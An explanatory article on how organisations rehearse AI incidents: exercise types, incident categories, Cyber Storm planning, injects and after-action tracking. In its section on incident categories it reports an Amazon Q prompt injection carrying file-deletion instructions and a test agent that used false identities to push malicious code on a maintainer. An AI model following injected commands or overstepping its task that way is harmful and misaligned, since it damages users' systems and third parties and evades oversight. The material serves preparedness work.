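# Rehearsing responses to AI incidents through simulated exercises

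## What incident exercises are and what counts as an AI incident

An incident exercise is a planned simulation in which people practise or test their response to an invented emergency. Fire services, hospitals, banks and electricity companies have long held them, and more recently some organisations have begun to base them on failures of AI systems. One scenario accompanies the *AI Incident Response Guidebook* (2024) from In-Q-Tel, a non-profit investor that finds technology for US intelligence agencies. It starts when a data scientist discovers bias in a deepfake detector while others are relying on it to judge a video with grave geopolitical consequences. The premise gives no sign of an intruder, and the player acting as the data scientist has to decide whether a biased tool is an incident at all and, if it is, whom to call: the security team, the company that built the detector, the lawyers,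 or the officials who want a verdict on the video.

### Seven forms of exercise

The usual American terms for exercises come from emergency management. *Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program* (2020), a doctrine maintained by the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), describes seven types. Seminars, workshops, tabletop exercises and games consist of discussion, while drills, functional exercises and full-scale exercises require participants to act, even if only by making the phone calls. FEMA's shorter guide, *Exercise Descriptions*, divides them the same way.

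| Form | What participants do | What it can test | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seminar | Listen to presentations, with little discussion | Very little; it gives everyone the same picture of plans and authorities | Lowest: speakers and a room |
| Workshop | Write something together, such as a procedure or a mutual aid agreement | Whether the parties can agree on a plan | Low, though many organisations must send someone |
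| Tabletop exercise | Say what they would do as a facilitator unfolds a scenario | Whether people understand their roles and whether the plan makes sense on paper | Low: an experienced facilitator and some hours of staff time |
| Game | Make decisions in teams, under rules, and face the consequences | How choices play out and which decisions matter most | Moderate: rules, data and sometimes computer models, but no real resources |
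| Drill | Carry out one procedure in one organisation | Whether that procedure works, measured against a set standard | Low to moderate, because the scope is narrow |
| Functional exercise | Make real decisions and communications in real time while staff simulate events in the field | Command, coordination and communication | High: controllers, evaluators and simulators |
| Full-scale exercise | Deploy people and equipment | The whole response, including logistics | Highest |

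The cost column ranks the types of exercise. FEMA describes full-scale exercises as typically the most resource-intensive, and the rest of the order is inferred from how many staff each type requires and whether anything has to be moved.

Suppose the data scientist's problem comes up in a tabletop. She says she would call the head of security, and the discussion moves on. Nobody learns whether the number works or whether anyone would answer on a Sunday. In a functional exercise she has to make the call, and much of the extra money goes toward having players carry out actions like this. More advanced tabletops are a little closer to functional exercises. Players still only describe what they would do, but the facilitator hands out pre-scripted messages that change the scenario, and the players' decisions affect what happens next.

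Strictly, a "drill" is the practice of one procedure, such as an evacuation, but people ordinarily use the word for any operational exercise, as in "multi-party drill".

### Training, testing and discovery

People hold exercises to train staff, to test a plan, or to find problems that nobody knew about, and each purpose needs a different design. *Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program*, a doctrine meant to cover every sort of exercise, lists benefits of all three kinds.

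If the aim is training, organisers can repeat a scenario until the players get it right, and a smooth run is a success. Testing a plan requires players who already know it, because otherwise a poor result may only show that they had never read it. FEMA requires organisations to have clear procedures and to train staff in them before running a drill.

The more formal exercises leave rather little room for discovery. In a functional exercise, the controllers typically work from a master scenario events list, which sets out "injects", the pieces of scenario information that players receive at set moments. The list is partly meant to keep play within boundaries that the planners drew in advance. Evaluators then compare what players did with the established plans and procedures. This is a sensible way to find out whether people follow a plan, but a poor way to find out what the plan's writers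 failed to imagine. Games leave more room for discovery because the people running them can work out the consequences of a decision during play and players can ask "what if".

An organisation with no procedure for handling a misbehaving AI agent cannot run a drill in the strict sense, because a drill tests an existing procedure. It can run a workshop to write the procedure, or a tabletop or game to find out what the procedure would have to contain. A company that reports a successful "AI incident exercise" may therefore have done any of several quite different things, and readers cannot tell which from the label alone.

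Under FEMA's doctrine, an exercise of any form should lead to an after-action report, which compares what the exercise showed with its objectives, and an improvement plan, which lists the corrections to make.

### Target, tool or source

People have been slow to agree on what counts as an AI incident. Sean McGregor heads the Responsible AI Collaborative, the non-profit behind a public database of AI incidents. In *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports*, a talk at a May 2026 workshop held by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), McGregor (2026) described the database's 6,173 reports as 6,173 debates. He sorted the material into security incidents, where the AI system is the target; misuse, where someone intends the harm; and accidents, where nobody does.

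At the same workshop, *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026) instead proposed two categories: attacks on AI systems, and "AI-induced incidents", which include both misuse and malfunction. A criminal who uses a model to help make a bioweapon therefore falls into the same category as a model that hallucinates. The threefold division is more useful for designing exercises because it separates cases in which responders have an adversary to pursue from those in which they do not.

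An AI system can be the target of an attack. In July 2025, an update to Amazon Q, a coding assistant, contained a prompt with instructions for the AI agent to delete files, shut down cloud servers and remove cloud data. Amazon issued a patch two days later, according to Help Net Security's *Prompt injection tags along as GenAI enters daily government use* (2026).

AI can also be an attacker's tool, and this is called an AI-enabled incident. In August 2026, the US National Security Agency (NSA) and other agencies warned that attackers were using AI-generated scripts to probe Siemens controllers, the small computers that run industrial machinery. ExecutiveGov's *NSA Issues Cyber Hygiene Guidance for AI-Enhanced Threats* (2026) reported that the attackers had disguised the scripts as legitimate monitoring software.

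The AI system can also be the source of the harm, as with the biased deepfake detector, which makes the incident AI-caused. Another example comes from tests that the UK government's AI Security Institute ran in July 2026. AI agents, which are systems that pursue a task over many steps using software tools, took unauthorised actions in the real world in 10 of 122 runs. One agent tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and used false identities to press the project's maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker*, an opinion piece in Eurasia Review, rightly warns against reading those numbers as a failure rate for commercial products, because the testers had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off some safeguards, and investigators found no resulting harm.

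These roles can overlap. The Amazon Q agent, for example, was a target that the attacker meant to turn into a tool. McGregor also observes that misuse becomes a security matter once a model has guardrails, because anyone who gets a hosted model to comply with a request it is supposed to refuse has defeated a security control. Nelson (2026), in *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents*, points out that in some incidents only the attacker uses AI, and asks what NIST's standard guidance on incident response, SP 800-61, should add for the defenders. Such incidents may need no new procedure. A factory whose controllers are attacked, for example, has to isolate and patch them whether a person or an AI wrote the script.

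The type of incident an exercise covers determines what it can reveal. When the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) gathered more than 50 AI experts for an exercise in 2024, it focused, according to SecurityWeek, on incidents that jeopardise the confidentiality, integrity or availability of an AI system and the systems or information connected with it. This is nearly the same as the category of AI as a target, and it is a poor fit for incidents in which an agent oversteps its task without anyone having tampered with it.

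### Control incidents and near-misses

On 16 October 2026, NIST, the NSA and CISA named that kind of event an "SI control incident" in a set of ten voluntary practices for organisations that train and evaluate highly capable agents. SI stands for "super intelligence", which federal agencies now write in place of "artificial intelligence" under an executive order of 29 September. MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’* explains that the new term covers the same systems as the old one.

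According to a legal commentary in the National Law Review, a control incident occurs when one or more agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the operator's explicit or implicit policies, controls or security measures that define the scope of the task or secure human oversight. A near-miss is an event that did not become a control incident but carried a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

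The definition does not require harm, so an agent that exceeds its limits without damaging anything has still caused an incident. The limits can also be unwritten. An operator who never thought to forbid an agent from inventing false identities can still say that it broke an implicit policy. The incident need not involve computer intrusion, and the agencies' examples include unauthorised financial transactions and unauthorised control of physical machinery. The biased deepfake detector falls outside the definition because it is not an agent and has not exceeded any limits, though its malfunction may be very serious.

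The key word is "uninstructed", which means that neither the operator nor any adversary directed the agent to take the action. Prompt injection means hiding instructions in material that a model reads, such as a web page or an email, so that the model follows them as if they came from its user. The agencies count actions as instructed if they result from prompt injection or from a deliberately backdoored model. So if the Amazon Q agent had deleted a customer's files, that would have been an attack on an AI system, not a control incident. The British test agent's approach to the maintainer looks like a clear control incident.

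TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a commentary by a co-founder of the security company Mitiga, calls the exclusion a blind spot. By the commentary's count, four AI companies disclosed roughly 30 accounts of unauthorised agent actions between July and October 2026, and about half reached an outside party. None of those outside parties was training or evaluating an agent at the time. Mitiga has a commercial interest because it sells security services, and the exclusion makes sense for a laboratory, because an agent that strayed by itself needs a different remedy from one that somebody tricked. But the point about victims holds. The maintainer who received that malicious code could not have known whether it came from a criminal, a hijacked agent or an agent on a government test. Responders will often have to act before anyone can tell which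 definition applies.

### Three senses of "without precedent"

People may call an AI incident unprecedented because it has a new cause, combines known failures in a new way, or unfolds at a new speed or scale. An exercise that prepares responders for one of these may do little to prepare them for another.

The British test is an example of a new cause. Eurasia Review notes that a legitimate account may have permission to use a tool even though the task does not authorise every use of it. In such a case, investigators who look for stolen credentials will find none. Japan AISI, the country's AI safety institute, argues that established frameworks such as SP 800-61 do not deal adequately with decisions whose reasons nobody can observe, or with abnormal behaviour that nobody can control. Events are also harder to reconstruct, because AI systems may give different outputs under similar conditions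 and investigators may be unable to reproduce an incident. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* lists this difficulty among the findings of the May workshop.

Incidents that combine several failures can arise from ordinary mistakes. TechRadar reported that in Anthropic's 2026 incidents, the test machines had a live internet connection because of a misunderstanding between the company and its evaluation partner, while the models had been told that they were in an offline simulation. Misunderstandings with contractors, wrong network settings and inaccurate briefings are all common, but the involvement of a capable AI agent was new.

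Participants in the NIST workshop warned that automated attacks and agent failures may unfold faster than human responders can react, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. They also discussed how an agent may have access to many connected services, so isolating one machine may not stop it. These are expert concerns, not measurements, but they are specific enough to build a scenario on.

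These senses call for different forms of exercise. Where the combination is new, existing plans mostly still apply, and a functional exercise with several organisations can show where those plans don't fit together. An exercise that tests speed needs a running clock, which rules out the ordinary tabletop, where the scenario is paused until the discussion finishes. Where the cause is new, there may be no plan to test yet, so organisers have to start with workshops and games.

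It is an empirical question whether organisations can usefully rehearse for AI incidents that lack a precedent, and whether they retain what they learn until a real event. The best evidence would compare organisations that had rehearsed for such an incident with similar ones that had not, after both had experienced it. Short of that, exercise doctrine sets out how practitioners believe a large exercise should run, and records of corrective action show whether anyone fixed the problems it exposed. Controlled studies can isolate an exercise's effect on participants. When a real event has followed an exercise, researchers can compare the response with the rehearsal. AI exercises and scenario games are closer in subject but show only how people behaved in a simulation. The AI agent incidents of 2026 were real, and the people who had to respond left some record of how they coped.

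## How a large exercise is designed and run

Planners of a large exercise should decide what they want to find out before they choose the emergency. *Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program* (HSEEP), FEMA's exercise doctrine, follows this order, but planners easily reverse it. If they start from an exciting scenario, such as a blackout, they may notice only afterwards that nobody had to use the procedure that most needed testing.

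Cyber Storm, a US national cyber exercise that began in 2006, is a useful example of the process because CISA, its current sponsor, publishes an account of the planning as well as the results. The latest edition with a public report took place in April 2024. According to CISA's *Cyber Storm IX* (2024), it lasted three days, focused on food and agriculture, and involved more than 2,200 participants from over 200 organisations. More than 100 of these were private organisations, from 12 critical infrastructure sectors. Participants also included 35 federal departments and agencies, 11 partner countries and 13 states, though some of these only observed or attended a seminar.

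CISA's report classes the 2024 edition of Cyber Storm as a functional exercise. HSToday's *CISA's Cyber Storm X Marks Two Decades of National Cybersecurity Preparedness Exercises*, which announces the next edition for autumn 2026, calls the series "full-scale", but that is wrong by FEMA's definitions because nobody had to move physical supplies.

### Objectives, capabilities and critical tasks

Under HSEEP, senior leaders set priorities based on risk assessments and on failures in earlier exercises and real incidents. A planning team then turns one or more of those priorities into objectives, which should be specific, measurable, achievable, relevant and time-bound. In FEMA's sample objective, the staff of "Central City" must write a public alert about a hazardous spill and send it through the city's notification system within 15 minutes of being told about the spill, following the communications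 annex of the emergency plan. An evaluator can judge whether they met the objective, with little room for dispute, by timing them and checking their actions against the annex.

The planners match each objective to a capability, which HSEEP defines as the means to accomplish a mission by performing related tasks, under specified conditions, to a target level of performance. In Central City the capability would be public warning and the target 15 minutes. The critical tasks are the steps staff must complete to reach the target: taking in the report, drafting the alert and sending it. Separating these tasks helps show where a delay occurred. If the alert takes 40 minutes, officials need to know whether the report sat unread or five people argued over the wording, because the remedies are different.

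CISA's objectives for Cyber Storm IX were less specific. The four objectives were to exercise and evaluate response and collaboration, clarify roles, assess information sharing, and review national policy. None has a deadline or a standard, so it is hard to see how anyone could have failed to meet one. The objectives were broad largely because the exercise was so big. A grocery chain, the National Security Agency and Finland's cyber security centre have no common procedure that an evaluator could time, and CISA relied on a lead planner in each organisation to help define the outcomes that organisation wanted. Any more specific tests were therefore set within individual organisations, and CISA's public report does not give their results.

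### Planning meetings

HSEEP sets out five planning meetings, though smaller organisations can merge the first two. CISA held all five for Cyber Storm IX during about 18 months of planning.

| Meeting | What the planners settle | Cyber Storm IX |
|---|---|---|
| Concept and objectives | Scope, proposed objectives, who will take part and how far | 15 December 2022, about 100 people |
| Initial planning | Final objectives, the plans to test, an outline of the scenario | 21 March 2023, about 260 |
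| Midterm planning | Details and timeline of the scenario | 22 August 2023, about 225 |
| Master scenario events list | Each inject, its recipient and the expected response | 12 December 2023, about 250 |
| Final planning | Approval of documents and logistics, with no major changes | 12 March 2024, about 200 |

Most of the drafting happens between the meetings. Each organisation can also sign an "extent of play" agreement, which sets out what it will do and for how long. Without one, a controller may write injects for a legal department that did not plan to take part.

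The people at these meetings normally do not play in the exercise. HSEEP calls them "trusted agents" because they know the scenario and have to keep it from the colleagues they will later watch. Organisations that are short of staff may let someone both plan and play, though that person will then know the scenario in advance.

CISA also ran six smaller events during the cycle: three seminars for states and three tabletop exercises for partners and food companies. This follows HSEEP's advice to run a series of increasingly complex exercises. Without the smaller events, a company whose staff had never read its response plan would not discover this until the full exercise, which is expensive and lasts three days.

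Planning an exercise can also produce findings, and CISA's report draws partly on discoveries made during design. A theme in both planning and play was that incident response staff were unfamiliar with their employers' contracts with cloud providers, and most participants had never examined those contracts in depth. It makes sense that planning exposed this gap, because anyone who writes an inject in which the provider restores an account must first find out what the provider has promised.

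For its Cyber Europe exercise of 2014, ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, held separate technical, operational and strategic phases months apart. Cyber Storm IX instead had front-line customer care staff, security engineers, lawyers, press officers and executives take part in the same three days. Separate phases are easier to schedule and let engineers work on a hard technical problem undisturbed. But they are worse at showing problems between the levels, such as those in Cyber Storm, where participants were unsure when to bring in lawyers, press officers and business leaders, and what to tell them.

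### The scenario

A scenario needs conditions that let players show whether they can meet the objectives, technical details such as times and damage, and a general story that explains both. Under HSEEP, it should also be plausible, which is difficult when 200 organisations run different systems.

The attackers in Cyber Storm IX were an invented group, the NS9 Snakes. They exploited careless software development and poor control over who could log in to cloud services and with what powers. Their tool was a fictional rootkit (software that gives an intruder hidden, privileged access) called ADAMWare, which the planners derived from real vulnerabilities that had leaked in 2016. Some participants exposed few applications to the internet, so the basic attack would not have worked against them, and the planners gave the attackers other ways in. Some of these organisations received phishing emails,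 and others fell victim to a "watering hole", a compromised website that their staff visit. Without changes like these, participants can correctly object that the attack could not happen at their organisation.

The technical events in the scenario then had effects that shoppers would notice. HSToday reported that food moved more slowly from factories to shops, payment systems failed at grocers, and media reports added to the confusion. These problems gave press officers and executives something to do and gave companies a reason to talk to one another. Few companies would have had that reason if each had suffered a private intrusion.

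The scenario must be consistent once players begin comparing notes. HSEEP provides for a "ground truth" document, which records the facts that may not change, and for an adviser who makes sure they don't change during play. If the intruder entered a company in February with passwords supposedly stolen from its supplier, but didn't enter the supplier until March, good investigators will find the contradiction and waste an afternoon on it.

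NATO planners divide a storyline into events, events into incidents, and incidents into individual injects. Participants can share the upper levels while the lower ones vary. In the alliance's Cyber Coalition exercise, for example, each country tailors broad storylines to its own infrastructure, according to The Irish Times' *‘There is real pressure’* (2026).

### From an objective to a list of injects

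HSEEP gives every entry in the master scenario events list a number, a scenario time, an event type, a means of delivery, a sender, an intended recipient, the message, the expected response, the objective it serves, and space for notes. The expected response is the most important field, because a planner who cannot write it down does not yet know what the inject is for.

Take an invented company, Northfield Foods, which distributes groceries and runs its ordering system on a cloud provider's computers. Its response plan tells staff to call the provider if they lose control of an administrator account, but nobody has ever made the call. The planners write this objective:

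*Within 90 minutes of receiving evidence that an intruder holds an administrator account, Northfield's incident team will open an emergency case with the cloud provider and submit everything the provider needs to restore control, in accordance with the company's cloud incident plan.*

The capability is recovering an account with outside help, and the target is to do so within 90 minutes. The critical tasks include declaring an incident and finding the provider's emergency number. The task most likely to fail is proving to the provider, over a channel the intruder cannot read, that the caller speaks for Northfield. Several organisations in Cyber Storm IX discovered similar gaps in their knowledge of which documents account recovery would require and how long it would take.

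| Time | Recipient | Inject | Expected action | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 09:00 | Help desk | A "depot manager" phones: nobody there can log in to the ordering system | Pass the report to the security team | Minutes until security has it; target 15 |
| 09:20 | Security analyst | Email with a log extract: an unknown administrator account, created at 03:12 | Declare an incident and name a leader | Minutes until declaration; target 15. The 90-minute clock starts on receipt |
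| 09:40 | Incident leader | A "network engineer" phones: the intruder is reading staff email and chat | Move the team to the backup channel in the plan | Minutes until everyone on the response list has answered there; target 20 |
| 10:10, only if nobody has called the provider | Incident leader | A "supplier" phones: its cloud provider has just restored its accounts | Call the provider's emergency line | Whether the call came before or after this prompt |
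| Five minutes after the call | Whoever made the call | The "provider" asks for the contract number and a signed authorisation from a named officer | Get both from the legal department and send them securely | Complete by 10:50, yes or no |

The fourth entry is what HSEEP calls a contingency inject, which controllers release only when players have not done something that the rest of the exercise depends on. If the team never thinks of the provider, the inject moves the exercise past the third entry so that it still tests Northfield's paperwork. The company can then learn both that the team forgot and that the documents were in a locked office. The evaluator has to record the prompt, because a write-up that reported only that the team submitted its case at 10:45 would hide the more serious failure, which is that the team had to be reminded of the provider.

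Players may also do something sensible that is not on the list. Northfield's engineers might regain control through their own emergency account. They would then not need the provider, and the last inject would never go out. It would be silly to mark that as a failure, but the critical task would go untested, and someone would have to decide on the spot whether to declare the emergency account broken.

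### Running the exercise

Controllers deliver those injects. HSEEP puts a master control cell in charge of the whole exercise, with further control cells at separate venues if there are several. Controllers in a simulation cell speak for people and organisations that are not taking part, such as the depot manager. One person manages the events list and decides whether to release contingency injects. If players act sooner than the writers expected, controllers note the time and let play continue.

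For Cyber Storm IX, the control cell sat at CISA's headquarters in Arlington, Virginia, while the players stayed at their normal workplaces around the world. CISA (2022) told prospective participants that its planning team would run the exercise together with representatives of the participating organisations. This helps because a controller from a grocery chain, for example, knows who answers the telephone there and can tell whether a strange reply is a mistake or the company's normal practice. Players saw invented news and social media posts on a simulated platform.

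Employees of real cloud providers staffed the simulation cell so that customers could call them for help, and they received far fewer inquiries than planners had expected. CISA suggests that organisations are slow to involve their providers. It concedes, however, that many had built their own capability and may not have needed help, and that some had not reached "discovery" of a cloud incident before the exercise ended. These explanations call for different remedies, and the exercise results cannot distinguish between them. A contingency inject like Northfield's fourth entry would at least have shown which organisations had discovered an incident and still didn't call.

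GridEx, which the North American electricity industry's information-sharing centre runs every two years, also relies on distributed play. Utilities take part from their own sites, and local planners adapt the common scenario to their part of the grid. Executives and officials hold a separate tabletop discussion. The design suits an industry in which hundreds of companies operate one connected system, because it exercises the people who would have to coordinate in a real incident. Planners can't cut off a city's power for practice, so they simulate the outages through injects.

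In Locked Shields, an annual exercise of the NATO-affiliated cyber defence centre in Tallinn, teams defend replica networks belonging to a fictional country while a red team attacks them live. A defender who overlooks an intruder loses the system, regardless of what is on the events list. The teams also deal with legal and media problems during the attacks. The drawback is that the networks are unfamiliar to every team, so success depends partly on how quickly a team learns them, which would matter less on its own networks.

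Exercises with live attacks also take many people to run. *Cyber Shield 2026 validates Guard cyber readiness for critical infrastructure defense* (Ramírez-Rodríguez, 2026) describes a two-week US National Guard exercise in which opposition forces attacked a simulated power sector. The exercise had more than 1,000 participants, needed 300 personnel to support it, and took over a year to plan.

### Evaluators, guides and the hotwash

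Evaluators work from an exercise evaluation guide, a form that planners write for an organisation's specific targets and critical tasks. The guide lists what to look for and has space to record what people did and when. Under HSEEP, evaluators commonly rate each task on a four-step scale, from performed without challenges down to unable to be performed. Northfield's team needed the prompt and then finished at 10:45, so the evaluator would probably choose one of the middle ratings and would have to explain it, which is more useful to the company than the rating alone.

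Planners should write the evaluation guides before they finish the scenario. Without a guide, an evaluator will record dramatic events rather than details such as a missing signature on an authorisation form.

Immediately after play, the players and a facilitator hold a "hotwash", a short discussion of what went well and badly. Controllers and evaluators hold their own debrief. Speed matters because people soon forget the order of events and start to remember their decisions as more reasonable than they were. The hotwash also lets evaluators ask players why they acted as they did. For example, an evaluator may have seen the incident leader wait 20 minutes before calling anyone, without knowing that he was looking for a phone number. The findings from these discussions go into the after-action report and improvement plan.

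Distributed exercises make this harder, because no organiser can put an independent observer beside each of 2,200 players. For Cyber Storm IX, CISA combined observations from the exercise with participants' questionnaires, stakeholder debriefs, the hotwash and a later after-action meeting. Participants can describe their own confusion well, but they are poor witnesses to what they missed, such as an intrusion their organisation never noticed.

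### What designers have to give up

More realistic exercises carry more risk, so organizers eventually limit realism for safety. CISA (2022) promised participants "no actual attacks", and injects in Cyber Storm describe an attack's effects to the people who would have experienced them. This is enough to test whom a company calls and how long approval takes. It shows less about whether the company's analysts would spot a real intruder among millions of ordinary log entries, because the organizers have already picked out the relevant information. Replica networks restore some of that difficulty, but players still know that an attack is coming, which gives them a large advantage.

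Small unrealistic details also add up. Northfield's email and chat keep working throughout the exercise, because switching them off would stop the company from selling food, so the team has to pretend not to see new messages. In Cyber Storm IX, some organisations discovered that their main method of communication was inoperable and that they had no second one on record. A simulated failure was enough to expose that gap, though a real one would probably be more unpleasant.

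The second difficulty is deciding how much freedom to give players. With complete freedom, they may solve the problem in an hour or pursue the wrong one for three days, and either way much of the events list goes unused. If controllers steer them towards every objective, evaluators can complete their forms, but the exercise no longer shows whether the players would have met those objectives on their own. For a known procedure, steering seems less harmful than leaving objectives untested, provided that evaluators record it. For an emergency without a procedure, much of what an organiser wants to see is where players depart from the expected course, so a full set of completed forms is some reason to suspect that controllers steered too much.

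Planners give up surprise more readily than any other condition of a real emergency. The first planning meeting for Cyber Storm IX took place 16 months before play. Executives' diaries fill up months ahead, and an exercise about high-level decisions is of little use if an executive sends a deputy who has no authority to make them. Planners can still conceal the content, and HSEEP's exercise plan for players gives the objectives and scope but leaves out the scenario. A scheduled exercise still lacks the bad luck of a real emergency, which can begin on a public holiday when the one knowledgeable engineer is on a plane. Even so, participants in Cyber Storm IX reported trouble from inexperienced help-desk staff and from the absence of experienced incident commanders and system experts. Planners can add to this disruption by removing a key person halfway through, or they can test the out-of-hours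 phone list in a separate, unannounced drill that needs no executives.

CISA gave its participants a "no-fault learning environment" instead of grades, and it is hard to see an alternative when participation is voluntary. If a regulator or a customer could read their marks, companies would send their best team or nobody. Locked Shields does score its teams, which makes results comparable and gives people a reason to try hard, but also a reason to study the scoring. The drawback of the no-fault approach is that CISA's report seldom gives numbers, only that "some", "many" or "several" organisations had a difficulty. A reader cannot work out what share of companies lacked a backup channel in 2024, so there is no baseline for the next edition. Organisers could publish anonymous counts without embarrassing anyone, but unfortunately they rarely do.

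### Keeping the exercise apart from real events

A realistic exercise can cause a real emergency if people outside it mistake its messages for genuine ones. The risk is greatest when players use their ordinary equipment. In Cyber Storm IX, players responded from their regular workplaces and communicated through standard channels (CISA, 2024). In such an exercise, a player could carelessly forward a message about a poisoned food shipment to someone who doesn't know it is fictional.

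The first protection is labelling. HSEEP requires planners to mark documents and messages clearly as exercise material. On the telephone, controllers and players usually open with a phrase such as "this is an exercise", and they use a separate code phrase to signal that what follows is real. Organisers commonly issue a directory of exercise contacts, so that a player who tries to call the fire brigade reaches the simulation cell instead. FEMA advises announcing the exercise beforehand if the public might see something alarming. A simulated media platform keeps invented headlines off real social networks, where people would copy them without the label.

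Real emergencies can happen during an exercise. HSEEP recommends dedicated medical staff who don't take part in the exercise, a safety controller for dangerous field work, and agreed procedures for calling real help. Planners also need to settle who can halt the exercise and how a player can report malware that isn't part of the scenario. This is a practical concern in cyber exercises, because an attacker who knew the dates would find a security team inclined to dismiss anything odd as part of the scenario.

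Labels on simulated data offer no protection if the data enter a system that has no place to show the labels. On the morning of 9 November 1979, simulated data caused screens at NORAD, the joint US and Canadian command that watches for air and missile attack, to show a massive Soviet missile launch. The same picture appeared at the Pentagon and at Strategic Air Command, which controlled American bombers and land-based missiles. Fighters took off, as did the aircraft from which the president would have directed a nuclear war, though the president was not on board. Meanwhile, officers checked the satellites and radars that should have produced the warning and found that they had detected nothing. The alarm lasted about six minutes.

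The missiles on the display came from a recorded attack scenario used for testing, which had got into the live warning system, though accounts differ on exactly how. The simulation was realistic enough that nobody could have told from the display that the attack wasn't real. The people who doubted it were right to check a source that the simulation had not affected. NORAD later built a separate facility for testing software away from the operational computers.

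The confusion was reversed in Anthropic's 2026 incidents, where the supposedly offline simulation was connected to the internet. In both cases, organisers need to separate the systems physically or by network controls, then test the separation before play starts, for instance by checking that a computer on the exercise network cannot reach an outside address.

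## How lessons are recorded, tracked and tested again

A problem found in an exercise persists until someone changes how people work. Northfield Foods, the invented grocery distributor, now has such a problem to fix because its incident team did not call the cloud provider until a controller prompted it.

### From an evaluator's note to a changed procedure

The evaluator first turns the note into an observation for the after-action report: "The team contacted the provider only after a prompt, 52 minutes after receiving evidence of the intruder." The evaluator deliberately leaves out a remedy. Under FEMA's *After-Action Report/Improvement Plan* (2020), the standard American template, writers state the gap in the observation and keep corrective actions for the improvement plan. An evaluator who writes "staff need more training" assumes a cause before anyone has investigated it.

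The evaluator then looks for the cause. Suppose she asks the incident leader why he didn't call the provider, and learns he was following a two-page checklist from the help desk. The checklist doesn't list the provider because it dates from before Northfield moved its ordering system to the cloud. The full plan does, but nobody opens a 60-page plan during an incident, so more training in the plan wouldn't have helped much. If the leader had instead believed he needed the lawyers' permission to call, a new checklist would be useless, and the company would have to give him the authority.

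Managers use the evaluator's rating of the task to help rank this finding among 20 others. At an after-action meeting, participants then correct the facts in the draft report, and managers agree who will do what.

Their decisions go into the improvement plan. FEMA's *HSEEP Information Sheet* (2020) applies the same five-part test to corrective actions and exercise objectives.

| | Weak version | Strong version |
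|---|---|---|
| Action | Consider ways to improve coordination with the cloud provider | Make "call the provider's emergency line" the third step on the incident checklist, with the number and contract reference |
| Cause it addresses | None stated | The checklist is older than the cloud contract |
| Owner | IT department | Head of security; whoever takes over the job takes over the action |
| Resources | None | Three days of staff time, which the finance director has approved |
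| Date | Ongoing | 30 June |
| Proof that it is done | The owner reports it complete | An internal auditor finds the new checklist at the help desk and with every on-call leader |
| Repeat test | None | An unannounced night drill in September, led by someone who missed the exercise; the call must go out within 15 minutes, without a prompt |

The last two rows record whether the action was completed and whether it worked. In June the auditor finds the new checklist everywhere and closes the action. In the September drill the leader makes the call after nine minutes, but the number on the checklist belongs to the provider's sales office, which is closed at night. Northfield has done everything it promised but still cannot reach its provider. It corrects the number, and a second drill in October succeeds.

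Northfield had identified a lesson but did not learn it until October. *National Preparedness*, a 2020 report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, uses a military definition in which a lesson learned "results in an internalized change to capability, process, or procedure". In ordinary use, "lessons learned" is often a heading for a list of problems that nobody has fixed yet. Requiring a successful test as well as a change is stricter than the military definition, and the sales office shows why the test is worth the effort.

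### Completion rates

Federal audits give some idea of how often the process fails, though each measured something different. In 2012 the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), FEMA's parent department, reviewed FEMA's handling of corrective actions from national exercises in 2007 and 2009. Fewer than 40 per cent were complete, according to a press release from the House Homeland Security Committee Democrats, *FEMA National Level Exercises Lessons Not Realized* (2012), which does not give the total number of actions. The inspector general's summary, *FEMA's Management of Corrective Actions and Lessons Learned from National-Level Exercises* (2012), criticises FEMA for not validating corrective actions. Some of the completed actions may therefore have been like Northfield's first checklist.

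Organisations can also mark corrective actions as finished too early. In 2009 GAO reviewed the exercises of Northern Command, the military headquarters that defends US territory and supports civil authorities in disasters, and found that it was closing about a fifth of its corrective actions prematurely. GAO also read the summary reports of 11 large exercises, but nobody could find the report of a twelfth, held in 2003. Six of the 11 reports had a section on lessons, and only one of those six gave more than a title and a status for each lesson.

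Many reviews never get as far as corrective actions. GAO found that by January 2020 FEMA had completed after-action reviews for 29 per cent of the major disasters since January 2017, although its policy required one for each. Another 43 per cent were pending or under way, and FEMA had put off the remaining 27 per cent or did not know their status. These were reviews of real disasters, and staff who should have been writing up one hurricane were often responding to the next. The record for exercises may be better, since states had to report within 90 days on any exercise they paid for with federal homeland security grants.

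These percentages cannot be combined into one rate of learning. They come from the US federal government, most are more than a decade old, and none measures whether anyone performed better in the next emergency. But they suggest that an organisation's list of corrective actions is poor evidence of its preparedness.

### How findings disappear

The first problem is vague wording, because nobody can tell whether a vague action is complete. TOPOFF 4, a 2007 national exercise about a radioactive bomb, produced 54 corrective actions. The DHS Office of Inspector General listed ten of them in *FEMA's Implementation of Recommendations from Top Officials 4* (2010), and five begin with "consider", "evaluate" or "investigate". An official could truthfully report one of these, "Consider mechanisms to promote cross-jurisdictional coordination by public affairs officials", as done after only thinking about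 it.

Even a clear corrective action needs someone responsible for carrying it out. After TOPOFF 4, FEMA entered the actions in a central database, but each department decided whether to carry out its own, and FEMA could not compel any of them. Some departments never named a contact, and others often did not replace a contact who left. FEMA managers told the DHS Office of Inspector General that running the exercises had received more emphasis than correcting the problems they revealed. The office recommended regulations on reporting, then accepted FEMA's offer to work out an arrangement with the White House instead. Four years later, GAO found that departments monitored their corrective actions from national exercises but did not report the status of those actions.

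Corrective actions can also stall for lack of money, because organisations may know about a weakness for years and still spend their budgets elsewhere. When US states and territories assessed their own capabilities, about half the ratings for disaster housing fell in the lowest category every year from 2013 to 2017. Yet GAO calculated that only about $2.4 million of the $8.3 billion in federal preparedness grants between 2013 and 2018 went to disaster housing. Officials said they needed the grants to maintain the capabilities they already had, and that some counties could not otherwise have employed an emergency manager. Many also regarded housing as a federal job.

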